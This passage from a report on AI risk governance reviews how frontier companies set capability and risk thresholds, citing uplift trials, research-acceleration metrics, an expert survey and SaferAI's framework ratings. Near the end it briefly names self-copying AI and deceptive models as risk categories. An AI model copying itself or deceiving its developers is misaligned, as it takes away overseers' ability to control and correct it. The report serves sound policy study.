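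Existing tests do not fill the gap. Models score near the maximum on some written tests of planning, so those tests can no longer detect improvement. Anthropic's trials with human participants cover more of the process, but other companies cannot easily repeat them. In one series, participants' protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the doubling Anthropic had set in advance as its mark. Evaluators then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results had no margins of error, so these differences may be due to chance.

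The paper could only outline what a future threshold might look like. For example, a model might cross it if an attacker's chance of success doubled in at least a tenth of simulated scenarios, mainly because the model helped with the physical stages. That would require experts to estimate the model's effect on each stage, and nobody has published such estimates in a form that all the companies accept.

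### Rate of progress for automated research

Anterola and colleagues did not try to estimate the harm from automated AI research, because it has no precedent and could make many other risks worse without causing any one particular harm. They instead used the most lenient of the three companies' thresholds, reasoning that all three had implicitly accepted at least that much. That threshold, based on OpenAI's Critical level, was progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months.

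They argue that this matches Anthropic's April 2026 doubling test in that a year at double speed and three months at five times the normal speed both put a company one year ahead of the normal trend. But a company that progressed at three times the normal speed indefinitely would exceed Anthropic's threshold and never reach the proposed one.

The paper measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's best score on its own version of the index rose from 145 to 161 points in the 134 days before Claude Mythos Preview, a rate of 43.6 points a year. That was about 2.7 times the earlier rate of 16.4 points a year, well short of five times. Seven months later, Anthropic declared that it had met its own research threshold.

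Outsiders can check this threshold more easily than a forecast based on private data. The normal rate is calculated from a fixed period, because otherwise a gradual acceleration would keep raising it. But the threshold can detect an acceleration only after it has begun, and it does not show whether AI was the cause. It also does not link five times the normal rate to any amount of harm.

### A survey of 166 experts

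In September and October 2024, researchers from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI asked experts how AI thresholds should work. They invited 379 people from government, business, universities and civil society, and 166 took part. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) report how participants rated their agreement with 98 statements, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

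| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below risk thresholds | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| Capability thresholds should be based on models of how harm could occur | 1.05 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or numeric ranges | 0.62 |
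| Capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds | 0.54 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts' average response was exactly 0 on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release. They thus broadly shared the view of Koessler and colleagues that risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them. Schuett helped write both papers, so the agreement is not fully independent.

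Respondents from the private sector were less in favour of deriving capability thresholds from risk, averaging −0.08 compared with 0.70 for everyone else. This group had only about 25 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The experts gave almost equal, moderate support to three ways of choosing an acceptable risk: expert opinion, numbers from other industries and cost-benefit analysis. Schuett and colleagues never directly asked whether thresholds are desirable, and they warn that their questions may have implied this.

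### How companies justify the risk they accept

The nonprofit SaferAI first published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* in December 2025 and later revised it. The paper rates the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent.

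Defining an acceptable level of risk was among the weakest areas. Meta scored 22 percent, OpenAI 16 and xAI 13, and almost all the others scored below 10. Meta lists outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI's framework refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. None of the twelve companies combined a severity with a probability or described how it had decided what risk to accept. They also did not show in advance that their safeguards would keep the remaining risk acceptable.

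These scores measure what companies have written down, so a company with careful internal practices and a vague document would score badly. SaferAI also had a stake in the exercise, because it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and because one of the raters had co-written the proposal that the rating criteria follow. But anyone can check the central finding by looking for a probability in the frameworks.

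### Measuring risk against rivals' models

Some companies judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds to what would happen without it. If attackers can already get the same help from a rival's model, a company that withholds its own may prevent little harm and lose customers. Koessler and colleagues also think marginal risk is usually the right measure for existing dangers such as cybercrime. They want it stated in absolute terms, because a small percentage increase in a large harm can still be large. If cybercrime already costs $500 billion, a 1 percent rise would add $5 billion.

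The main dispute is over which baseline to use when measuring the risk a model adds. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows the company to justify releasing a model because it adds little risk compared with competitors' models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the previous version had no such provision. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible.

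The objection is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If every company may release a model that adds up to 10 percent to the harm possible with the best existing model, ten releases at that limit would raise the possible harm to about 2.6 times its starting level, without any company exceeding the limit. The problem is worse if companies also include in the baseline models they expect their rivals to release. Koessler and colleagues warned that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to do so.

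A fixed baseline, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic use for biological weapons, prevents this drift, but it cannot show whether withholding one more model would prevent any harm today. A marginal comparison can, but if companies use only that, none of them is responsible for the total risk. A company could use both, the fixed comparison to measure how far the danger has risen and the marginal one to measure what its own decision would change.

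### Confidence without estimates

Critics worry that the frameworks make AI risk management look more mature than it is. Ziosi and colleagues warn that some emerging safety practices may undermine established ways of managing risk. SaferAI's raters consider the current frameworks more useful for companies' own learning than for holding them to account, because outsiders cannot tell from terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" when a company has broken a commitment.

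A precise number can also mislead. Koessler and colleagues pointed out that a company could use an uncertain calculation to make the result it wanted look plausible. The $67.9 billion figure in the cyberattack calculation would look much more reliable without its pages of caveats.

Developers reply that they have no reliable estimates to use. Cohere left risks such as self-copying AI out of its framework because it considered studies of their likelihood too immature. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds for deceptive models exploratory and sets no acceptable level of risk for them. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

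The failed attempt to calculate a biological threshold supports the developers on this point. However, their reply explains why they cannot say how large a risk is, but not why they have not said how large a risk they would accept. A company can choose a limit before anyone can measure the risk reliably. Stating a limit would not prove that the company's models were safe, but it would let others object to the number. Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to choose the limit, because the public bears most of the harm if the choice is wrong.
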